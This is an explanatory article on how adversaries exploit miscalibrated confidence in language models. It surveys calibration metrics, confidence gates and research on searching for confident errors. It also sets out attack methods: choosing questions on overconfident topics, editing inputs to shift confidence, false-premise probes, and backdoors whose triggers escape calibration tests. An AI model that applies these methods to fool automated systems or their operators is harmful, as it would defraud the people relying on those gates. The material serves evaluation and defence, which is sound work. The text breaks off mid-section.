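# How adversaries exploit miscalibrated confidence in language models

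## What a confidence score promises, and why it matters who picks the questions

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can report its confidence in each answer, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. People build software that acts on these numbers. An insurer's program, for example, might pay a claim when a model reports 95% confidence that the claim is valid, and send the claim to a clerk when the model reports 60%. This is sensible only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level.

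Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a simple example: a model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell beforehand which answers are right. The set of answers depends on who picks the questions. During testing, this is usually a developer using a benchmark. After release, users pick the questions, and a few of them profit from the model's mistakes. A dishonest claimant, for example, looks for a confident error, which is a wrong answer given with high confidence.

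### Where the number comes from

Engineers get a confidence score out of a language model in three main ways, and the three can disagree about the same answer.

One way to get a confidence score is to read the model's output probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives a probability for the whole answer. This tends to give long answers low scores. Ten tokens at 95% each multiply to about 60%, so engineers often take the tenth root, which brings the figure back to 95%. Both numbers describe the same answer, and nothing in the model determines which one should count as its confidence.

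Another way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and measure how often the answers agree. Eight matching answers out of ten might count as 80%. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two methods of this type did best overall, though the results varied with the task. Measuring agreement takes extra computation, and it measures consistency, not truth, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten scores 100%. In one experiment in *Pause and Reflect* (2026), the model Gemma-4-E4B gave so many unanimous wrong answers to mathematics problems that a procedure for holding errors to 5% left every question unanswered.

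The last way to measure confidence is to ask the model. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in its text, in words or as a number ("I am 80% sure"). According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, in models trained to follow instructions it is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities, but it shifts with the phrasing of the request. Its main practical advantage is that it requires only the model's text. A company that rents a closed model may not see token probabilities, which leaves it with agreement and stated confidence.

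### Measuring calibration, and acting on it

To measure calibration an evaluator needs two things for each answer: the confidence, and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

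ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. A bin that holds a fifth of the answers, with 85% confidence and 75% accuracy, adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The result depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. A system can also get a result of zero simply by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

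The Brier score, which dates from 1950, closes that loophole. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and only the true probabilities minimize it.

Developers seldom publish either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. A company that wants to rely on a model's confidence scores usually has to do its own measurements.

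Relying on a confidence score usually means building a confidence gate, a rule that acts on an answer automatically when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person or another model. The two measures of a gate's performance are coverage, the share of answers that pass, and selective risk, the share of passing answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct, also lowers selective risk. An operator can fix the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both versions.

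In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used a labelled sample to set the gate's threshold for an image classifier, and proved a bound on the selective risk. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% certainty while the classifier answered for almost 60% of the images. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. The guarantee holds only if later images come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold.

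### One average over two kinds of question

Suppose a hypothetical tax helpline answers 10,000 questions and reports 90% confidence every time. It correctly answers 95% of the 9,000 questions about wages (8,550) and 45% of the 1,000 questions about foreign income (450). That makes 9,000 correct answers, or 90% accuracy. Every answer falls in the same bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so the ECE is 0.

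Now a caller asks only about foreign income. The helpline still reports 90% confidence, but only 45% of its answers are right, a gap of 45 points. Nobody has changed the model or reworded a question. Foreign income is an overconfident region, meaning a describable set of questions on which the model's accuracy is well below its confidence. The caller is using question selection, which means exploiting a model by choosing which ordinary questions to ask.

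The Brier score alone would not have revealed the problem. The helpline scores 0.09, but so would a helpline that was 90% accurate on both topics and reported 90% confidence. A system that reported 95% on wages and 45% on foreign income would score 0.0675, but an evaluator would have to build that system to make the comparison. A confidence gate doesn't help either. With the threshold at 85%, every answer passes, and when the caller picks the questions, selective risk rises from 10% to 55% while coverage stays at 100%. No other threshold would separate the topics, because their confidence scores are identical.

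The operator could monitor incoming scores and see a steady 90%. Counting questions by topic would reveal the change if the operator tracked the relevant topic, but it would not reveal how accurate the answers on that topic are. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Without some assumption about how correctness behaves on the new questions, no procedure can guarantee calibration on them from the questions and scores alone, so someone has to check answers.

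Real systems behave like the helpline, though less neatly. Afrin and Shihab asked small open models to judge whether answers were correct, across eight kinds of task that included arithmetic, summaries and code. The Brier scores of the judges' raw confidence ran from 0.125 to 0.875. The average was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by giving 50% confidence every time. Each score rests on only 24 questions, so the extremes are partly noise, but noise affects the average less. In *Pause and Reflect*, a threshold fitted on an easier set of problems and then applied to a harder one produced several times the intended error rate for two small models. A third model, which was about equally accurate on both sets, stayed close to its target. Refitting the threshold on 25 labelled problems from the new set brought errors back under control in every case, but the models answered fewer questions.

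The signal behind the score can also mean something different when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a method that learns to predict agreement among samples from token probabilities. It had a low ECE on questions like those it was fitted on, but did worse than the raw token probabilities on different mathematics problems.

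The researchers in these experiments swapped datasets without meaning to do harm, and such a swap can just as easily err in the harmless direction, toward underconfidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions it answered correctly more often, so it had to become more confident to be well calibrated. An adversary would deliberately choose questions on which the model is overconfident.

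### How far a chosen mix can push the gap

A caller who can make every question about foreign income is an extreme case. Suppose instead that no kind of question can become more than three times as common as before. Foreign income can then rise from 10% of the questions to 30%. Accuracy falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%, and the gap is 10 points instead of 45.

The same sum works for any number of kinds. Let pₖ be the ordinary share of kind k, and wₖ the factor by which the adversary multiplies that share. Then

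gap = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ · (confₖ − accₖ)

where the new shares wₖ · pₖ must add up to 1. In the capped example foreign income has a weight of 3 and contributes 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points; wages, on which the helpline is slightly underconfident, take back 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If the system is calibrated on the ordinary mix, then a caller who asks at random (all weights equal to 1) gets a gap of zero. The adversary gains only by putting the heavy weights where confidence exceeds accuracy.

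Afrin and Shihab state two conditions for this reweighting. Accuracy within each kind of question must stay the same, and the adversary must ask only kinds of questions that appeared in the original sample. They also prove that the calibration error on the new mix is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the formula gives a lower bound on that error.

Statisticians reached the same capped adversary by asking how badly a model might serve a group of people nobody had thought to test separately. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, take the worst average performance over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. A cap of three corresponds to α = 1/3. The worst third of the helpline's questions consists of all 1,000 on foreign income plus 2,333 on wages, and accuracy on that third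 is again 80%. In finance, the same quantity is called the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst outcomes. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, obtain an equivalent worst case by limiting how much more probable any event may become. They warn that reweighting records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where things happen that the records do not contain.

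Suppose ordinary callers behave as before and an adversary supplies about 22% of the calls, all on foreign income, bringing that topic to 30% of the total. The operator's overall accuracy is then 80%, but accuracy on the adversary's own calls is still 45%. A cap therefore helps an operator who loses a small amount on each wrong answer, but does very little for one whom a single wrong answer could ruin.

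### The adversary who already knows the errors

Everything so far has let the adversary distinguish questions by topic. Li and colleagues leave the choice of distinguishing features open, and it runs from a single attribute, such as a patient's age, up to the complete question together with its correct answer. At that far end each question is a kind of its own, on which the model is simply right or wrong, and the adversary knows which. Accuracy on the helpline then depends on two things, what the adversary can tell apart and whether the cap applies:

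| What the adversary can tell apart | Accuracy with no cap | Accuracy with a cap of three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| The topic | 45% | 80% |
| Which individual answers are wrong | 0% | 70% |

Even a perfectly calibrated system can score zero when an adversary picks the questions. If a system is calibrated at 90%, a tenth of its answers at that level are wrong, and someone who knows which ones can ask only those questions. The same is true of a system calibrated at 99%. Guarantees that hold over many groups of questions at once could rule out a pocket of errors like the one in foreign-income questions, but they could not stop someone from picking out individual questions the system gets wrong. Because a calibrated system still makes errors, ten confident errors prove little by themselves. A hundred answers given at 90% confidence should include about ten errors, so a fair test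 has to look for more than that.

So I would not ask whether an adversary with perfect knowledge can win. The useful question is what the knowledge costs.

On the helpline, a caller who asks questions at random needs ten on average to get one wrong answer. A caller who asks only about wages needs twenty, and one who has discovered that the helpline often gets foreign income wrong needs fewer than two. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the crudest version, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unedited examples until one fails. Every defence the paper surveyed was open to this attack, since each had a test error above zero. The paper gives the example of a phone app that decided whether a photograph showed a hot dog. Twitter users with no evident expertise fooled it with objects they had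 to hand, including a granola bar and a traffic cone.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds in a separate passage that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeat reliably and occur across different models. An attacker also has to know the right answer to recognise an error, and may face consequences for a failed attempt. For example, a website might ban someone the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture.

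### Choosing questions, editing inputs, altering the model

Choosing the questions is the weakest capability an adversary can have. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists six capabilities in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, including sending queries to a model, changing its inputs, and controlling its training data, parameters or source code. For confidence scores, these six reduce to three, and each requires a different investigation.

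An attacker who can only choose questions needs access to the system and some influence over what people ask it. We need to find out whether there are kinds of questions on which the model is overconfident, whether a person can describe them well enough to produce more, and how many queries it takes to find them.

An attacker who can edit inputs can do more than one who can only choose them. The edit might swap a word in a question or adjust some pixels in an image. An answer-changing attack makes a correct answer wrong, whatever happens to confidence. A calibration attack changes the model's confidence but not its answer, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will miss it. It can still lift a wrong answer above the threshold for acceptance, or push so many correct answers below it that the clerks have more referrals than they can handle. The threat depends on how large an edit the attacker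 can get away with and how far confidence moves in response. Large edits are often acceptable to an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model that reads handwritten digits and had been trained to withstand small changes to the pixels. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to send queries. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which edit will change the confidence score, while one who lacks them has to experiment, which gives the operator a chance to notice.

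Altering the model is the greatest of the three powers. The attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data, changing the parameters, or tampering with the code. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored model can have an ECE of 0 on every test set that lacks the trigger, because those tests don't measure its confidence when the trigger is present. An operator therefore has to ask who trained the model, who could have changed it since, and whether any inspection could find a trigger that nobody has described.

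## Searching a pool of questions for confident errors

Researchers first studied question selection on classifiers, programs that sort items such as web pages or photographs into fixed categories and attach a confidence to each label. Most of these researchers wanted to help the people who would rely on the classifier, but an attacker can also learn from their searches how many items someone has to check before finding confident errors.

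### Paying people to fool a classifier

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that wants to keep its clients' advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up fewer than one page in a thousand. If the classifier is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer who inspects pages at random has to look at about 20,000 to find one hateful page that was classified as harmless. Those 20,000 will also include about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful. Checking the pages with the lowest confidence finds errors faster, but only on pages that the low scores already mark as doubtful. The researchers wanted to find errors made with high confidence, which they called "unknown unknowns".

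The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them for pages that the classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for a human judge to rule on each page, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the researchers began showing the classifier's verdict immediately, workers sent in the easiest errors, which were harmless pages flagged as hateful. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The researchers then created a separate task for finding offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless, and tied payment to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned one cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for an error. Errors made at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and errors at 75% earned less.

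For comparison, other reviewers checked a sample of pages spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of these pages, compared with 27% of the pages that the paid workers submitted. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. The workers' percentages somewhat overstate their success at finding errors, because they saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page and could drop any page it got right, and nobody counted the dropped pages.

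The errors the workers found also had something in common. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of these pages, and it could separate offensive pages from harmless ones among the rest. This would have been hard if the errors had been unrelated. The same model did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample. An attacker who finds one confident error of this sort can therefore expect to find more like it.

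### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

The workers could search the whole web, with only their hunches to guide them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automated the choice of which items to check. Its search algorithm starts with a pool of unlabelled items that the classifier has placed, with confidence above 65%, in a category where mistakes are serious. The algorithm can send up to a fifth of the pool, one item at a time, to a labeller who gives the true category. It gains one point for each confident error it finds and loses up to 0.2 points per label to account for the labeller's time.

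The algorithm first divides the pool into groups. A standard pattern-mining program supplies candidate descriptions, each a combination of conditions on an item's features, such as "contains the word *dull* and not the word *funny*". Each description gets a penalty, which is lower if the description is short and if the items it covers are close to one another, in both features and confidence, and far from the items under other descriptions. The algorithm repeatedly picks the description that covers the most ungrouped items relative to its penalty, until every item has a group. Finding the best set of descriptions is computationally intractable, but this greedy procedure is guaranteed to come within a factor of ln N of it, where N is the number of items.

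It then has to decide which group to draw from. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best and those he has barely tried. Here each group is a machine. The algorithm draws one item from every group, and after that it always draws from the group with the highest value of

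ūᵢ + bᵢ

where ūᵢ is the average reward from group i so far and bᵢ is a bonus that is large for groups with few labels. It picks an item from that group at random, sends it to the labeller, updates both terms and removes the item from the pool.

Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that a machine's payout stays the same, but a group of 50 photographs runs out of errors as the searcher finds them. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight. They weight each result by the number of items left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in, so a result from when 40 items remained counts half as much once 20 remain.

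These searches work only if confident errors cluster and the searcher can see features that distinguish the clusters. Without such features, no algorithm would do better than picking questions at random.

In three of the four experiments, the researchers created the clusters themselves. Two of these used text. One had 10,000 sentences about films to classify as positive or negative, and the other had 10,000 sentences to classify as subjective or objective. The researchers removed whole subgroups from the training data in both. For the third, they used 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs to build a training set that included only black dogs and cats that weren't black. In the fourth experiment, which was closer to what happens in practice, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books.

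Lakkaraju and colleagues found that their grouping concentrated the confident errors in fewer groups than chance would. Entropy, which is lower when the errors are less evenly spread over the groups, was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. They then compared the complete method with four simpler ones: picking items at random, picking those with the lowest confidence, and two ways of picking those least like the training data. They measured each method's cumulative regret, which is how much less reward it earned than a searcher who always draws from the best group. The new method had the lowest regret on all four datasets, even though two of the simpler methods had access to the training data and it did not. On the photographs, it kept drawing white chihuahuas until none were left and mostly ignored white cats, which the classifier had learned to recognise.

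These results show that a search can find a gap in the training data if the gap exists and causes clustered errors. They provide little evidence of how common such gaps are in classifiers that nobody has deliberately damaged.

### Rewarding coverage, and the baseline that beat it

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected to rewarding each error with one point. That rule gives the tenth photograph of nearly the same cat as much credit as the first sign of an entirely different weakness. It also counts an error in a rare kind of item as much as one in a common kind. When they ran an ideal bandit strategy on cat and dog photographs, most of the first five errors it found were photographs of mackerel tabbies near a cage.

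They proposed to value a set of errors by how much of the pool it helps to explain:

U = Σₓ cₓ · max sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every item x in the pool, cₓ is the classifier's confidence in its verdict on x, and the maximum is the similarity between x and the closest error q found so far. Finding a second tabby adds almost nothing to U, because the first is already similar to the same items. Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates each item's chance of being an error and picks the item with the highest expected gain in U. On versions of the same four datasets, it scored 24–46% higher than the bandit method. They acknowledge that this comparison put the bandit method at a disadvantage, because its designers had built it to maximise something else. On average, their algorithm achieved 61% of the score of a greedy searcher that knew where the errors were.

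Bansal and Weld also reported that their search beat the simple strategy of labelling the least confident items first. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) compared the two strategies on 1,000 random samples from each of the four datasets, with 100 labels per run. The simple strategy typically scored higher on all four, even by Bansal and Weld's own measure, U. Maurer and Bennette explain that U uses the confidence of an error's neighbours, not of the error itself, so a search can score well by finding many errors made at 66% confidence, as long as some more confident items lie nearby. They were promoting a rival method, but they ran many trials, and their explanation can be checked against the formula.

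Near-duplicates may also be less of a problem than they seemed. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) measured how widely each search ranged over three collections of photographs. The bandit method, the coverage method and random sampling covered the pool about equally well.

### Counting the errors that confidence already predicts

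Maurer and Bennette raised a more basic objection to both earlier methods. A searcher who labels 100 items on which the model was 65% confident and finds 35 errors has learned only that the confidence scores were accurate.

If a model is calibrated, an answer given with confidence c has a probability of 1 − c of being wrong, so the expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − c over all the answers checked. Maurer and Bennette divide the number of errors found by this sum and call the result the standardized discovery ratio. A ratio of 1 means that errors occurred at the expected rate. They adapted the ratio from medical statistics, where researchers compare the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from the patients' initial risks.

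Suppose an evaluator decides to test a model on inheritance tax and draws 200 questions at random, and the model answers each with 95% confidence. The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.05 = 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. If 30 answers are wrong, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 3, and a model that was calibrated on this subject would do that badly less than once in ten million such tests. Fifteen errors would be much weaker evidence, because a calibrated model makes 15 or more about 8% of the time. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so it wouldn't apply to 200 rewordings of one question, which would be closer to a single observation.

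A search for overconfidence needs a different reward. Maurer and Bennette adapted theirs from the facility location problem, which involves placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. An error made with confidence c earns log(1/(1 − c)), which is about 1.0 at 65% confidence, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. They add up these rewards and subtract the average distance from each item in the pool to the nearest error found, which encourages the search to spread out. After each label, the algorithm refits a simple statistical model that predicts which items are likely to be errors.

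How much this helped depended on where the overconfidence was. On the two sets of film sentences, most of it was just above the 65% threshold, and all four searches that Maurer and Bennette compared had similar ratios. On the book reviews and the photographs, it was at higher confidence, and the new search usually did best. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage method and 1.6 times that of the bandit method.

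### Using small edits to find weak answers

Bennette and colleagues found a better clue in how easily a classifier's verdict changes. For each photograph, a program looks for a small change to the pixels that flips the verdict. It starts with a heavily altered copy that the classifier already puts in a different category, then moves it step by step back towards the original without restoring the original verdict. Photographs with more confident verdicts usually need bigger changes. The searcher fits a curve to this pattern and sends the labeller the photographs furthest below it, whose verdicts flipped more easily than their confidence would suggest. The altered copies are used only to choose what to check, and the labeller, or an attacker who copies the method, uses the original photographs.

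The researchers first recalibrated their classifiers on held-out data so that ordinary miscalibration would not produce the result. The cat and dog classifier, trained this time without black cats, showed very little overconfidence on its test photographs overall. But after 20 labels, the new search had found about four times as many errors as expected from the confidence scores, while the other searches had found close to the expected number. Many of the errors were pale dogs, or dogs on pale backgrounds, that the classifier had identified as cats. The ratio of actual to expected errors fell as the search went on, but it was still above two after 50 labels.

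Like the tax helpline, the trained classifier is well calibrated over the whole test set but far too confident on a small group of items. A searcher can find that group with a few dozen labels, but the program has to query the classifier many times for each photograph in the pool. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to other kinds of data by training a stand-in model to reproduce the classifier's confidence and using it to work out the edits. The paper placed no limit on the number of queries. An attacker could not query as freely if the system charged for queries or watched for unusual numbers of them.

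### Measuring again on fresh questions

Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio in a large random sample is above 1, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence. They warn that the proof does not cover items picked out by a search. The helpline, for example, is perfectly calibrated over all its calls, but its ratio on foreign-income questions is 5.5, because 55% of those answers are wrong and the scores predict 10%. A high ratio from a search may therefore reflect real overconfidence on one group of questions in a model that is calibrated on average.

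A group's high error rate may also be luck. Suppose a model gives every answer with 95% confidence and is wrong 5% of the time on every kind of question. An evaluator checks 20,000 answers and sorts them into 1,000 groups of 20. The average group contains one error, but two or three groups will probably contain five or more by chance. If the evaluator picks out the worst group, its error rate will probably be at least 25%, which is at least five times the rate that the confidence scores predict. If the evaluator then draws 200 new questions from the same group, the model will get about ten wrong, as the confidence scores predict.

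The test for excess errors is therefore valid only if the evaluator chose the region before seeing the answers being counted. An evaluator who knows that there were exactly 1,000 groups can correct for that number. This is much harder after a search through combinations of features, because the algorithm could have formed a vast number of groups and the evaluator sees only the ones it selected. It is safer to use the search to suggest a region, write down a rule for what belongs to it, and test the rule on questions that were not used in the search. Twenty questions are too few for this test. If the true error rate in the region is 15%, they will produce about three errors, and a calibrated model makes three or more about 8% of the time. With 200 questions, the region would produce about 30 errors, compared with about 10 for a calibrated model.

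Somebody also has to be able to use the rule to collect more questions. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave each group a short description to help designers understand the errors, and such a description could serve as the rule. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program learns readable rules that approximate the classifier's confident verdicts, and paid workers try to find items that contradict them. Researchers have since run similar searches on language models, where a description is easier to use because anyone can write another question about a named subject.

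An attacker can sometimes skip the retest. If a system accepts the same question twice and gives the same answer, the attacker can exploit a single confirmed error, whether or not it belongs to a larger region of errors. An attacker who needs a new question each time, such as a claimant filing a series of different claims, needs the region to be real and loses money if it appeared only by chance.

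## Finding the subjects on which language models are overconfident

The searches described so far began with a fixed pool of photographs, reviews or web pages. A language model will answer almost any question, so someone looking for subjects on which it is overconfident has to produce the questions as well as choose among them. The searcher needs a confidence score for each reply and questions with known answers, which another language model can write from a reference work. The search can be done without access to the model's parameters.

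### Searching by topic

A simple search starts with a list of topics and a few dozen questions on each. The searcher asks the model the questions, records the confidence and correctness of every answer, and subtracts accuracy from average confidence for each topic. The searcher then asks more questions on the topics with large gaps and divides those topics into narrower ones, while still asking a few questions on topics that have barely been tried, much as the bandit algorithm divided its labels among groups of photographs. The topic with the largest gap may rank first by chance, so it has to pass the test for excess errors on fresh questions.

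The subject with the highest error rate may not be the one on which a model is most overconfident. Suppose a model answers questions about customs duties with 45% confidence and gets 40% right, and answers questions about foreign pensions with 95% confidence and gets 70% right. Someone searching only for errors would choose customs duties, where 60% of the answers are wrong. But the model is nearly calibrated there, and a confidence gate with a threshold of 90% would stop all of those answers. On pensions, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 points, and all the wrong answers would pass the gate.

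Two recent automated searches look for errors in general. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia as the source of both questions and answers. Its method, stochastic error ascent, begins with 40 random paragraphs. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions from each paragraph, and the model under test answers them. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the program searches for articles on similar subjects, then for similar paragraphs within those articles. It picks 40 of the matching paragraphs at random for the next round. It also records which failed paragraph led to which, and stops searching from any paragraph whose successors had an average error rate below one half. Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions.

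Across eight models, the questions found this way had an average error rate of 38%. AutoBencher, an earlier program that builds difficult tests from Wikipedia topics, reached 30% with the same number of questions. When Song and colleagues replaced the similarity step with random choice, the error rate barely rose from round to round, so a language model's errors cluster by subject. Writing the questions cost about $30 per model, and answering them cost between 35 cents and $48. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found no faulty answers.

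*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that grows a tree of test questions. At each step, the program either tries a new topic or writes variations on an earlier question, favouring branches that have a high failure rate or few visits. Neither method uses the model's confidence to guide the search. An attacker could adapt either one by collecting a confidence score with each answer and searching where confidence most exceeds accuracy, instead of where the error rate is highest. These experiments don't show how well that would work, because confident errors might cluster less tightly than errors in general.

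People can also do this by hand. For *GRACE* (2025), a test that compares models' calibration with humans', writers composed quiz questions as a series of clues. After every sentence, they saw the model's current guess and its confidence. This let them see which clue made the model confident in a wrong answer.

### Obscure facts, failing code and missing information

Questions about people seem to be no better a target than questions about dates or numbers. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on 4,326 short factual questions. Questions about people were the hardest, but the models were no more overconfident about them. The ECE averaged 72 points for people, dates and numbers alike, and 64 points for places. Since overall accuracy ran from about 5% to 35%, nearly all of this error has to be overconfidence.

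The form of the question affected calibration far more than its subject did. When Chhikara listed the correct answer alongside three wrong ones, average ECE on questions about people fell from 72 points to 22. For GPT-4o, ECE over all questions fell from 45 points to less than 4. The models were overconfident on hard factual questions without answer options, and a company that tested GPT-4o only on multiple-choice questions would have missed this.

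Subject matter makes a difference in some tests. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions from 11 domains. The model got 36% of them wrong, and more than half of those errors came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Okutomi also tested a second prompt, which instructed the model to criticise its answer and allowed it to abstain. Confident errors fell from 21% of all questions to 6%, but the model answered only 57% of them. The new prompt helped most in medical epidemiology and social statistics, but made the results worse in entertainment, literature and technical standards.

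Okutomi then tried to predict which domains would benefit. The error rate under the first prompt was a good predictor (rank correlation 0.85), but the uncertainty in the model's stated confidence (−0.07) and the amount that confidence moved between prompts (−0.04) were not. These figures are imprecise because they cover only 11 domains, but they suggest that an outsider can't find the weak subjects from confidence scores alone.

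Sensitivity to small changes may also fail to reveal confident errors in language models, though it worked on photographs. The image classifier often changed its confident wrong answers after unusually small edits. Okutomi added small random changes to the internal representation of questions in three open models, and their internal states moved about as far on confident errors as on confident correct answers. This is weak evidence because the errors were GPT-4.1 mini's, and the three open models may have made different ones.

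Code offers a cleaner check, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) compared four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the average probability of a program's tokens as the model's confidence in it. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that rely heavily on library functions, only 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs passed. Its confidence averaged 95.6% on the programs that failed and 94.3% on those that passed. None of the quarter of its programs with the highest confidence passed, whereas a random quarter would have included about 19 passing programs. For QwenCoder, another of the four models, none of the tenth with the highest confidence passed either.

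The same score was useful on another benchmark with simpler tasks, MBPP+, where CodeLlama passed 46% of tasks overall and 66% of the tenth on which it was most confident. An operator who set up a confidence gate on MBPP+ and then used it for work like BigCodeBench would be selecting failures. Token probabilities measure how predictable each piece of the text was, not whether the program works. In one of the paper's examples, CodeLlama wrote a program that compared only neighbouring items in a list instead of every pair, with about the same confidence as for a correct solution.

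Recalibrating the scores did not help much. On MBPP+, it cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average confidence from 0.459 to 0.248, but predicting a 46% chance of passing for every program would also have scored 0.248. The recalibrated confidence was right on average, but users could learn almost nothing from it about which programs would pass.

A question can also lack the information that the model needs to answer it. In a test with 500 medical exam questions, researchers removed the correct option to see whether models would decline to choose and, separately, reworded prompts to make the clinical picture uncertain. Accuracy fell, but confidence changed little. Some models still chose a wrong option with high confidence when the correct one was missing, while others were better at abstaining. A dishonest claimant could create the same situation by leaving a fact off a form.

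### A model that is almost always 99% sure

Some systems are overconfident on nearly every subject. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model that Apple builds into its devices and lets outside developers use in their apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs without a server to check its output. On 2,900 factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and its ECE was 70 points, so it was right about 29% of the time.

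A score with an ECE this large could still rank answers correctly. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. The Apple model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, so no threshold on it could usefully filter out wrong answers. Three other small models had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

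When a model's confidence stays near 99%, its overconfidence on any topic is about 99% minus its accuracy. Nearly all its errors are then confident ones, so an attacker could use stochastic error ascent unchanged to find them. But the attacker hardly needs to search, because 68% of the answers to these questions were confident errors.

Even so, questions with a false premise stood out. Pandey and colleagues wrote 110 of them, such as requests for some property of a thing that doesn't exist. The model confidently invented an answer to 69% of them, compared with 26%, 13% and 7% for the three other models. It declined less than 1% of 150 ordinary questions, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain its objections to false premises. These questions suit an attacker well, because anyone can make up a nonexistent thing and know, without looking anything up, that any substantive answer is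 wrong.

The audit then looked for some other sign of trouble. A program that saw 15 visible features of an answer, including its length, readability and hedging words, could barely separate confident errors from confident correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.55. Pandey and colleagues also compared several possible warning signals on trivia questions and school mathematics problems, this time letting the model write freely:

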